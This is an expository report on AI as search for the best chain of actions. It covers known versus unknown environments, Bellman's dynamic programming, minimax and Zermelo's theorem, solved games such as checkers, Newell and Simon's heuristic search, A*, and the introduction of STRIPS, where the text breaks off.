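# Intelligence as a search for the best chain of actions, and what changes when the environment is unknown

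## Actions, environments and plans

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever receives those actions and sends something back. In one of the field's first accounts of intelligence, the agent searches for the best chain of actions. It uses a model of its environment to work out where each possible chain would lead, then carries out the best one. Route planners do this with roads, and chess programs do something close to it with moves.

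Potapov and Rodionov (2012) write in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* that search for the best chain of actions can solve any problem, but only in "known determined settings" and with unlimited computational resources. They offer no proof or reference for this claim, which is background to their paper on how an agent might compress its sensory history. Solomonoff's universal prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, can extend the model to unknown environments, provided that these are computable. Potapov and Rodionov warn that this extension makes the problem of computing resources worse, and that an agent with no bias towards our particular world may need a very long time to learn enough to survive, even with infinite computing power.

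The three conditions in the claim are easy to confuse. An environment is known if the agent has its rules in advance, and deterministic if the same sequence of actions always produces the same results. With unlimited computing, the agent can examine every possibility before it has to act. Each condition can fail on its own. A vending machine with unlabelled buttons is deterministic but unknown. Backgammon has known rules, but its dice make it non-deterministic. A large sliding-tile puzzle is known and deterministic, but it has too many positions to search exhaustively with limited computing.

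Researchers have removed the conditions one after another. Heuristic search, from the 1950s on, dropped the assumption of unlimited computing, and planning under uncertainty dropped determinism. Solomonoff's prediction and the AIXI agent, which combines that prediction with search, dropped the assumption of a known environment. Poole and Mackworth, in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, describe much of the history of AI this way, as starting from a simple case and adding complexity along one dimension at a time. But they also argue that the dimensions interact, and that a really intelligent agent has to do without many simplifying assumptions at once. AIXI, for example, handles an unknown environment by assuming unlimited computing again, and no computer can run it, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges.

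One can also doubt that an agent with all three conditions shows any intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects psychologists' definitions of intelligence to develop a formal one for machines. It finds that the definitions strongly emphasize learning and adaptation, and concludes that they do not describe the ability to deal with a fully known environment. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) object on computational grounds. Chess is very easy with infinite resources, but brute force does not seem smart, so they distinguish efficient from inefficient intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a search to solve them.

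### The cycle of action, observation and reward

The usual way to make such problems definite is to divide time into numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$. The environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and then cycle $k+1$ begins. The record of everything that has passed between them, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots$, is the history. The environment's response may depend on the whole history and not only on the latest action, which is why the scheme covers so many problems. (In *Universal Intelligence* the environment goes first. Nothing hangs on this.)

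Reward defines the agent's goal. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to one task, and explaining a goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which, as *Universal Intelligence* remarks, is too much to ask even of a dog or a cat. A numerical reward requires very little of the agent. Its task is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward.

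For example, an environment might have two doors, with a prize behind one of them. The agent has two possible actions, opening the left door or opening the right door, and can take only one. It then observes what is behind that door and receives a reward of 1 for the prize or 0 for anything else. If the agent knows the prize is on the left, its search only has to compare a reward of 1 for opening the left door with 0 for opening the right, so it opens the left door.

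The agent's horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. A horizon of 1 is enough for the doors. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe, where no player makes more than five moves, but not for chess. Hutter imagines a chess-playing agent that receives a reward only when it wins a game. With a horizon of 1, it would play very badly, even if it also received rewards for the pieces on the board.

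The choice of horizon can reverse the ranking of two agents. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on, so an agent that counts only the next 500 cycles does better with the quick agent's strategy. Many researchers replace the fixed cut-off with a gradual discount, which multiplies the weight of a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42, and the effective horizon is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ steps.

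The remaining term in Potapov and Rodionov's claim is "computable". An environment is computable if a program can calculate, for any history and any next action, the probability of each possible response. The responses may be random. An environment that tosses coins is computable because a very short program gives the probability of heads on each toss, even though no program prints the sequence that a typical endless run of tosses produces. *The New AI* calls computability a weak assumption, on the grounds that without it nobody could formally specify the environment. *Universal Intelligence* adds that there is no evidence that the physical universe can't be simulated on a computer in this sense. A lack of contrary evidence is thin support for a claim about the universe, but the assumption is far weaker than a common one in earlier work, that the best next action depends only on the current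 input.

### Action chains and policies

An action chain is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out regardless of what it observes. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the history so far.

In a known deterministic environment, the difference between a policy and a chain of actions hardly matters. Following a policy there leads to exactly one sequence of observations, so the agent can work out beforehand which actions the policy would choose and follow that list instead. Potapov and Rodionov use this later in their paper. Once their agent has settled on a single best model of its environment, they let it search over action chains directly, because chains up to a given horizon have bounded complexity, while policies are programs and can be arbitrarily complex.

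Now suppose that the agent does not know which of two doors hides the prize. If it may open only one, no chain of actions is certain to succeed, so the agent has no conformant plan. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines such a plan as an action sequence that the agent can execute, and that reaches the goal, from every possible initial state. If the agent may open both doors, opening left and then right is a conformant plan. Not knowing the initial state therefore doesn't by itself rule out a chain that is certain to succeed, but it does when an action that helps in one possible case spoils the other.

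*Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes a security robot that must make sure a window is locked after nine in the evening. The robot knows the window is not open, but not whether it is locked or merely closed. Flipping the lock secures a closed window but unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal from both starting points. The robot succeeds if it checks the window and flips the lock only when the window is unlocked. Planning researchers call this a conditional plan, since it contains a sensing action and an if-then branch, and any such plan is a small policy. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* confirms that some problems have a conditional solution but no conformant one, which would be a single sequence of actions that works from every possible starting point.

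The same approach works with the doors if the agent has a third action, looking through the keyhole of the left door. The policy "look, then open left if the prize is there and right if it is not" finds the prize in either case.

Many practical programs work without policies. They search for the best chain of actions, carry out the first action, and search again using what they observe. This is often good enough, but it fails in the example with the two doors. Suppose the prize gives a reward of 1 and is equally likely to be behind either door, and looking first reduces the reward by 0.1. The chain "open left" has an expected reward (the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 0.5, while "look, open left" and "look, open right" each have 0.4. The agent therefore opens a door without looking. The policy of looking and then opening the door with the prize has an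 expected reward of 0.9, but the agent doesn't consider it because it compares only fixed chains, which specify the door before the agent has looked.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"The agent does not know where the prize is" can describe quite different situations.

The agent may not know the outcome of a chance event. Suppose a coin toss places the prize behind one of two doors only when the agent turns a handle, and the agent knows this. Looking through the keyhole first is useless because the prize has not been placed yet. The agent already knows everything that can be known, so it can only average over the possible outcomes. With a fair coin, each door is worth 0.5. With a coin that favours the left door seven times in ten, the left door is worth 0.7.

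The agent may not know the present state. For example, it may understand perfectly how doors and keyholes work but not have seen which side the prize is on. Because the prize is already in place, one look gives the agent all the information it lacks.

The agent may also not know the rules. Suppose the game repeats every day and the agent does not know what determines where the prize is. The prize might always be on the left, alternate between sides, or appear behind whichever door the agent left shut the day before. The agent might not even know that it can look through a keyhole. Looking shows where the prize is today but reveals very little about tomorrow, so the agent has to infer the rule from the history, and any finite history fits many rules.

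*Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, distinguishes effect uncertainty, sensing uncertainty and learning. Calling a dog involves effect uncertainty, because even someone who knew the dog's exact state might not know what it would do. A doctor who sees the symptoms but not the disease faces sensing uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the present state. A delivery robot that has to find out how slippery a floor is from how shiny it looks needs to learn a rule it lacks.

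*Universal Intelligence* uses a coin game to show how chance and unknown rules combine. In each cycle, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so a player who knows the coins are fair should always guess "one" and cannot improve on that with experience. A player who suspects a bias should count heads over many rounds and switch to "two" once it has good reason to think that each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time (assuming both coins have the same bias).

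The distinction between an unknown state and unknown rules depends partly on how one describes the problem. A prize in an unknown place can be one environment with a hidden state, or two deterministic environments, "prize left" and "prize right", with the agent in one of them. Hutter uses a probability distribution over deterministic environments to represent either a world that behaves randomly or an agent that is unsure which world it is in, and the best policy is the same in both cases. Calculating that policy requires the distribution, so an agent that has a list of the possible rules with a correct probability for each is still, for this purpose, in a known environment. Hutter writes that things "drastically change" when the distribution itself is unknown.

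Coin-counting works because the same situation keeps recurring. Hutter considers an agent whose input comes from something like a video camera. By his rough figures, about $2^{16}$ bits pass between agent and environment in each cycle, which allows $2^{65536}$ different exchanges, and the agent lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles (about four billion). Almost no situation will recur exactly, so a tally of past results for each one would be nearly empty. The agent has to generalise, which requires some prior view of which regularities to expect.

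Even a sensible prior view can lead an agent to disaster. *Universal Intelligence* describes a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player receives the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player has seen the pattern and says yes. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived, but yes was still the right answer given what the player knew.

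## 1913 to 1957: why exhaustive search finds the best plan in a known world

An agent has a much easier task when it knows the rules and the present state and nothing happens by chance, because it can work out the result of any chain of actions before it acts.

Suppose such an agent has two actions, L and R, and a horizon of three steps, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible chains. If it starts with L, it receives 3 immediately and 1 at each remaining step, whatever it does next. If it chooses R three times, it receives 10 at the last step and nothing before. Every other chain yields 0.

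| Chains | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| LLL, LLR, LRL, LRR | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| RRR | 0, 0, 10 | 10 |
| RRL, RLR, RLL | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the largest immediate reward, chooses L and ends with 5. Exhaustive search compares all eight chains and finds RRR, which earns 10. Searching only two steps ahead would miss RRR, because after two steps L has earned 4 and RR has earned nothing.

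### Why no policy does better

The result holds for any finite number of actions $b$ and any finite horizon $m$. Since the environment is deterministic, each chain $a_1 \dots a_m$ leads to one sequence of rewards, with total $r_1 + \dots + r_m$. The agent knows the environment, so it can calculate this total without acting. There are $b^m$ chains, and a finite list of totals has a largest member. The agent can therefore find a best chain by calculating every total and picking a chain with the largest one.

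A policy without randomness always starts with the same action $a_1$, because nothing has happened yet for it to respond to. The environment returns a fixed observation and reward. Given this history, the policy chooses a fixed $a_2$, and so on up to $a_m$. The policy has therefore carried out one of the $b^m$ chains on the list, and its total reward cannot exceed the largest total there. A policy that chooses actions at random may carry out different chains on different runs, but its expected reward is a weighted average of totals from the list, so it cannot exceed the largest total either.

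The best policy can't do worse than the best chain either, since every chain is itself a policy that ignores its observations. But there are many more policies than chains. With two actions, three steps and two possible responses after each action, the agent may have to choose in $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ situations, which makes $2^7 = 128$ policies. In any one known deterministic environment, those 128 policies produce at most eight different histories.

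Hutter gives a formal version. He writes $q$ for the environment, $p$ for a policy, and $V_{km}^{pq}$ for the total reward that $p$ collects from $q$ in cycles $k$ to $m$. The best policy is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p V_{1m}^{pq},$$

and it follows that $V_{km}^{p^*q} \ge V_{km}^{pq}$ for every policy $p$ that has taken the same actions as $p^*$ before cycle $k$. In other words, the agent never has a reason to abandon the best plan halfway. If some other continuation earned more from cycle $k$ on, the agent could join it to the opening part of the best plan and get a total above the maximum, which is impossible.

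Hutter requires the set of inputs, the set of actions and the agent's lifetime to be finite, so that the agent can analyse every possible behaviour in advance. (For comparing chains, finitely many actions and steps are enough, because a known deterministic environment gives only one input at each point of each chain.) He writes that the ease of finding the best policy is "not remarkable", because the unrealistic assumption of a completely known deterministic environment has "trivialized everything".

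### Working backward from the last step

The agent can also find the best chain by starting at the end, a method that game theorists call backward induction. In the example, it first considers the last step. After R and R, choosing R gives a reward of 10 and choosing L gives 0, so the situation is worth 10. After R and L, the situation is worth 0. If the chain starts with L, the last step gives 1.

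It then moves back to the second step. If the agent began with R, another R leads to a situation worth 10 and L leads to one worth 0, so the situation after the first R is worth 10. If the agent began with L, it receives 1 now and 1 later, so the situation after the first L is worth 2. At the first step, L is worth $3 + 2 = 5$ and R is worth $0 + 10 = 10$, so the agent chooses R, as before.

With three steps this saves almost nothing, but the mathematician Richard Bellman saw how much it could save in longer problems. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes the "classical" approach of listing all possible sequences of decisions and comparing their returns, and calls it reasonable but often impractical. Bellman argues that this approach requires too much information, because an agent with a rule for what to do in its current state doesn't need the complete sequence of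 future decisions.

His method rests on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. Let $T_a(s)$ be the state that action $a$ produces from state $s$, and let $f_N(s)$ be the best return obtainable from $s$ with $N$ steps left. Then

$$f_N(s) = \max_a f_{N-1}(T_a(s)).$$

Bellman's return depends only on the final state, so to apply this equation to the example, one has to either include the running total in the state or add each step's reward inside the maximum.

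The saving comes from chains that arrive at the same state. If the example is extended to twenty steps, with the large prize for choosing R every time, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ chains. But at any step the agent can be in at most three relevant situations: it began with L, it has chosen only R, or it began with R and has since chosen L. The first two steps have fewer situations, so there are 57 decisions to work out instead of a million chains to compare, and the answer is just as exact.

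The saving disappears if no two chains lead to the same state. This happens in Hutter's general framework, where the environment's response can depend on anything in the past, so the state is the complete history. Backward induction then has to visit every branch that exhaustive search would.

Bellman uses "policy" in two senses, which can confuse a modern reader. He first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, or an action chain in this report's terms, and then treats an optimal policy as a rule that gives a decision for each state. He says both views are possible for deterministic processes, which agrees with the proof above. When chance affects the outcome, he considers listing the sequences "virtually impossible". His 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* applied the method to fields such as economics, logistics, scheduling and control.

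### When the environment is an opponent

So far we have assumed that the environment's response to each action is certain. In chess, an opponent who wants the agent to lose chooses the response.

Suppose an opponent chooses the second of the three actions in the example and wants the total to be as low as possible. If the agent starts with R, the opponent answers L and the agent gets 0. If it starts with L, it gets 5 whatever the opponent does. The agent should now start with L, although RRR still gives 10. The problem becomes a search for the best chain again only if the agent can predict the opponent exactly. If the opponent always answered R, for instance, the agent could choose R for both of its own actions and get 10.

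The general procedure is minimax: take the maximum over the agent's moves and the minimum over the opponent's, in the order in which they move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrates it with three possible moves for White and three replies to each. Scoring the nine resulting positions from White's point of view, he finds that Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6 respectively. White therefore chooses the move with +1. This guarantees White at least that score against any reply, but it takes no account of the opponent's weaknesses. In the example with L and R, a minimax player takes its 5 and never learns that this particular opponent would have blundered. (If chance chose the reply, the agent would take an average instead of a minimum, and the procedure would be expectimax.)

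If the search reaches the end of the game, it doesn't need to estimate how good a position is. Each final position is a win, a draw or a loss, and minimax carries these values back to the start. Shannon concludes that in every chess position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Two players with unlimited intellect would therefore know the result before the first move, and would either agree a draw or have one player resign.

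Game theorists often call this three-way result Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He asked whether the value of a chess position could be defined objectively, without relying on notions such as a "perfect player". Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, deny the claim in many textbooks that he proved the theorem by backward induction, and the English translation of his paper that they append supports them.

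Zermelo placed no limit on the length of a game and counted endless play as a draw, so a game might have no last move to work back from. He instead reasoned forward about sets of possible continuations. He argued that White can force a win within $r$ moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations that allows for every move Black might make and in which White always wins within $r$ moves.

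Zermelo was mostly interested in how long a forced win takes. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a longer win would pass through some position twice, and White could have played the first time as he did the second. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might not play the same way both times. Zermelo sent him a repaired proof, which Kőnig published in 1927. If White needs exactly $r$ moves to force a win from some position, some reply by Black must lead to a position from which White needs exactly $r-1$, or White could have won sooner. Repeating this argument gives a different position for each number of moves from $r$ down to 1, so $r$ can't exceed the number of positions.

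Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, finds that the 1913 paper does not fully prove the three-way result either. Zermelo never shows that when White cannot hold out for a given number of moves, Black has a strategy that forces a win within that number. This needs proof because Black might have an answer to each of White's strategies without having one strategy that answers them all. A modern proof would fill the gap by backward induction, which textbooks credit to Zermelo even though he left that step out. Schwalbe and Walker tentatively trace the first such proof to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory.

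Backward induction also requires that the game end. Shannon relies on the rule that a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In *Backward Induction and the Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chess*, Ewerhart (2001) argues that chess is still an infinite game, so the method does not strictly apply, but shows that the three-way result for the infinite version follows from the result for the finite one.

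### How much "any problem" covers

The proof supports a narrower claim than Potapov and Rodionov's, which is that search can solve any problem. It assumes their three conditions, plus a finite horizon, a stated reward and an environment that a program can compute.

Without a finite horizon, there may be no best chain of actions. An agent that earns 1 in every cycle and an agent that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so the totals no longer rank them. Hutter's related reason for restricting the lifetime is that the limit as $m$ grows might not exist. There may be no best chain even when every total is finite. Suppose the agent can take a prize once, at any step $k$, and the prize is worth $1 - 1/k$. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. Bellman meets the same difficulty with infinite processes, so he replaces the maximum in his equation with a supremum,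 the smallest number that no plan's total exceeds, until he can show that some plan reaches it.

Discounting solves much of this problem. If the agent has finitely many actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, then a best infinite chain exists and the discounted rewards after step 104 total less than 0.1. The agent can therefore come within 0.1 of the optimum by searching 104 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, however, an exhaustive search would have to compare about $2 \times 10^{31}$ chains.

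Exhaustive search also fails when the goal is unstated. Without the rewards in the table above, the agent can still work out all eight histories but has no grounds for preferring one. Shannon chose chess partly because its allowed moves and its aim, checkmate, are sharply defined. He hoped that similar machines would one day translate languages and orchestrate melodies, and he noted that solutions to such problems vary continuously in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. A search for the best translation first needs a measure of that quality, which unlimited computing doesn't supply.

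The environment may also be impossible to compute. Imagine a numbered list of all computer programs. At step $k$ the agent bets on whether program $k$ will eventually stop or run forever, and it receives 1 if it is right. This environment is deterministic, and for every horizon $m$ some chain of bets earns the full $m$. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a program stops, so no program can produce the best chain for every horizon, however long it runs. Someone could give the agent a table of correct answers for the first hundred bets, but it would still have no general method. The first half of the proof still holds because a best chain exists, but the agent can't find it by calculation.

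### The cost of looking at everything

An exhaustive search over $m$ steps, with $b$ possible actions at each step, must examine $b^m$ chains, so each added step multiplies the work by $b$. With ten actions and ten steps, there are ten billion chains.

Shannon estimated the number of variations in chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can go about $30 \times 30 = 900$ ways, which he rounds to $10^3$. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which gives $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$ variations. He calls this conservative, because players usually resign before checkmate and the machine would have to calculate all the way to it. At one variation per microsecond, he writes, the machine would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, but the division actually gives about $10^{106}$ years.

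Many of those variations pass through the same positions. Shannon puts the number of possible positions at roughly $10^{43}$ and considers a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for each. Working through positions instead of $10^{120}$ variations would save an enormous amount of work, for the same reason that Bellman's method does, but the dictionary would still be far too large to build.

Some games need no search. In Nim, players take matches from several piles. Shannon describes how to write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is in a losing position. He also proves that White can always get at least a draw in a variant of chess where players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of White's position, so Black has no winning move either.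 The proof doesn't show how White should play after the first move.

Researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. Hex on large boards is an example, because the first player can force a win but nobody knows how. A game is weakly solved when they also know a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position, and strongly solved when they know the result for every position that can arise.

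*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) presents a weak solution of checkers, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The team worked backward from the end of the game to calculate the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached this database or another proven result. The team estimated that the forward search took about $10^{14}$ computations, or one for every five million positions in the game.

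The team could skip so much because proving that one side never loses requires checking every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. The alpha-beta algorithm skips positions for a related reason. In Shannon's example, once White has a move worth +1, the search can reject another move as soon as it finds one Black reply that holds that move below +1, without checking the remaining replies. At best this reduces the work from about $b^m$ positions to $b^{m/2}$, without any loss of accuracy. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings in checkers.

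A calculation that ran for so many years may contain errors. Schaeffer and colleagues had parts of it independently verified. They also compared its main lines with human analysis and found no mistakes, although they call this comparison anecdotal. They argue that a single wrong value deep in the tree would almost certainly not change the final result.

Othello, with about $10^{28}$ positions, came next. The preprint *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it too is a draw, after a search that needed far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted. Takizawa released his data and programs. A program called MIGOS solved Go on the 5×5 board in 2003 and later on most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, but according to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) nobody has published its code or proof data, so readers have had to take its results on trust.

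Dictionaries like the one Shannon described exist for smaller games. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, built a look-up table for Connect Four, which researchers had believed infeasible. His method handles whole sets of positions at once. Connect Four has about $10^{14}$ positions by Schaeffer and colleagues' count. They estimated that chess has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) notes that even counting the valid positions in chess is difficult. Chess programs therefore stop searching long before the end of most games and estimate who is ahead. This method, called heuristic search, does not guarantee finding the best plan.

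## 1955 to 1994: heuristic search as a theory of intelligence

Chess programmers gave up exhaustive search because no machine could finish it. In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began to treat the same limitation as a clue to how people think. People can't examine every possibility either, yet they solve problems, so they must have ways to solve them by examining only a few.

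The group's first program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in symbolic logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic.

An exhaustive program would start from the axioms and apply every rule of inference in every possible way until it produced the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed to them about as sensible as having monkeys type out the museum's books. The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the theorem. To prove B, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It used rules of thumb to decide which of these smaller problems to drop. A heuristic is a rule or estimate like these that often shortens the search but may also mislead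 it. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the RAND Corporation report that specified the Logic Theorist, contrasts the program with the systematic algorithms that programmers ordinarily used, and likens its heuristics to those of human problem solvers.

### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver followed in about 1957. Its designers wanted to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any one subject, and they took many of its mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems. Its main technique was means-ends analysis, in which the program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

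In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player must move three discs, small, medium and large, from the left of three pegs to the right one. Anderson (1993) describes the puzzle as a problem space, which consists of the possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. The only operator moves the top disc on one peg to another peg, where it must be smaller than every disc already there. There are $3^3 = 27$ states, since each disc can be on any peg and the order of discs on a peg is fixed.

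Means-ends analysis begins with the large disc, which should be on the right peg and isn't. The other two discs lie on top of it. The medium disc has to go to the middle peg, because the right peg must stay free for the large one, but the small disc is on top of the medium one. So the program's current goal is to get the small disc out of the way without occupying the middle peg, and this it can do at once:

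1. Small disc to the right peg.
2. Medium disc to the middle peg.
3. Small disc to the middle peg, because it now occupies the large disc's destination.
4. Large disc to the right peg.
5. Small disc to the left peg, because the medium disc must move next.
6. Medium disc to the right peg.
7. Small disc to the right peg.

The player has two legal moves at the start and at most three in any later state, so there are up to $2 \times 3^6 = 1{,}458$ chains of seven moves. Means-ends analysis finds the right chain without trying any others.

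It does so only because it deals with the discs in a good order. Goldwater's lecture notes, *Cognitive Modeling*, list the sub-problems as the largest disc, then the intermediate one, then the smallest. A program that began with the smallest disc would put it on the right peg and then have to undo the move. The programmer supplied the order of importance to the General Problem Solver.

Some knowledge can replace search without using goals. Ruiz and Newell describe a strategy that never moves the same disc twice in a row and never returns a disc to the peg it last came from. With three discs, these rules permit exactly one move at every step after the first. After seven moves, the whole tower is on whichever peg, middle or right, the small disc moved to first.

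### Why scarce computing matters

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) drew a general claim from twenty years of such programs. The claim was about physical symbol systems, which are machines that store, combine and change symbols, and Newell and Simon counted human beings among them. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that these systems solve problems by search, generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution.

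They used the word "heuristic" because real systems have limited processing resources. They acknowledged that one can imagine a machine that searches an exponentially growing tree at a constant rate per level, but they considered only systems whose computing resources are scarce relative to the problem. For these systems, they wrote, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

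The order in which an agent examines chains of actions doesn't matter if it has enough computing to examine them all before it acts. If it can examine only a thousand out of $10^{120}$, the quality of the chain it finds depends almost entirely on which thousand it examines. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that a problem is hard because someone who knew too little about it would need a great deal of search to solve it.

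They illustrated this with the equation $AX + B = CX + D$. A program could try one number after another, or it could subtract $CX$ from both sides, then $B$, and divide by $A - C$. In the second method, each step removes a difference between the equation and the form "$X$ = something", and the search tree has only one branch. Their other example asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One could try all the arrangements, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists.

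Heuristics work only if solutions lie in a pattern that the system can detect and use. If solutions were scattered at random, no searcher could be more intelligent than another, and any difference in their success would be due to luck. Heuristic search therefore assumes that the environment has usable structure, instead of assuming unlimited computing power.

Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, and admitted that few programs yet performed at expert level. One objection is that it is so broad that even solving an equation without a wrong turn counts as search, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Another is that Newell and Simon underestimated brute force. They judged faster search an unpromising route to good chess because grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time explored up to a million and played like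 competent amateurs. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue still used heuristics to evaluate positions and to choose which lines to extend, but its computing power made up for much of the selectivity it lacked.

### A*: a heuristic with a guarantee

Heuristics could make the Logic Theorist miss a proof or a chess program miss the best move, but some heuristics reduce the search without that risk. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) showed how to use such heuristics to find the shortest path through a network, such as a road route between two cities.

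Their algorithm, A*, gives each place $n$ that it has reached a score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. For roads, $h$ can be the straight-line distance. A* keeps a list of open places, which it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the open place with the lowest $f$, closes it, and scores its neighbours. If it later finds a cheaper path to a closed place, it reopens that place. It stops when the place it takes is a goal.

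Suppose roads lead from the start to three towns: A at 4 km, B at 3 km and C at 2 km. The goal is 5 km by road from A and 8 km from B, and C is a dead end. In a straight line, the goal is 4 km from A, 7 km from B and 10 km from C.

| Town | $g$ | $h$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 |

A* explores A first and finds a 9 km route to the goal. It stops there because B and C both have scores above 9. With $h = 0$ everywhere, it would have explored C, B and A before stopping. If $h$ had been 8 km at A, A would have scored 12, and A* would have explored B and returned the 11 km route through it.

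The proof that A* returns a lowest-cost path requires that $0 \le h(n) \le h^*(n)$ for every $n$, where $h^*(n)$ is the lowest cost from $n$ to a goal, so $h$ never overestimates. It also assumes that some path to a goal exists, that each place has finitely many neighbours, and that every step costs at least some fixed $\delta > 0$. Let $g^*(n)$ be the lowest cost from the start to $n$, and $C^*$ the lowest cost from the start to a goal.

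Take any cheapest path from the start to a goal. As long as A* is running, there is an open place $n'$ on this path with $g(n') = g^*(n')$. At the beginning, the start itself is such a place. Later, consider the closed places on the path to which A* has already found a cheapest route, and take the one furthest along. It isn't the goal, or A* would have stopped. When A* explored it, A* also scored the next place on the path, $n'$, and thereby found a cheapest route to $n'$. Since $n'$ lies beyond the last closed place of this sort, it must be open. Its score is

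$$f(n') = g^*(n') + h(n') \le g^*(n') + h^*(n') = C^*.$$

If A* were about to stop at a goal $t$ reached by a path costing more than $C^*$, then $f(t) \ge g(t) > C^* \ge f(n')$, so $n'$ would have a lower score and A* would have to take it first. A* therefore can't stop with a path that costs more than $C^*$. It also can't run forever. Any place more than $C^*/\delta$ steps away costs more than $C^*$ to reach, so A* never explores it while $n'$ is open. Only finitely many places lie within that distance, and A* can reopen each only finitely often.

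Hart and colleagues also showed that, if the estimates are consistent with one another, no other algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee explores fewer places. How much of the search can be avoided depends on how good the estimate is. A perfect $h$ leads straight to the goal, while $h = 0$ preserves the guarantee but gives no direction. Finding an optimal solution can still take a great deal of computation. For sliding-tile puzzles on boards of any size, finding a shortest solution is NP-hard, which means that every known method has a running time that grows explosively with the size of the board.

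### STRIPS and the classical planning problem

A* needs a network to search, but for most tasks the network has far too many states to write out. Instead, the programmer describes the actions, and the program generates the states as it searches. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, introduced the standard way of doing this in 1971 with a planner called STRIPS.

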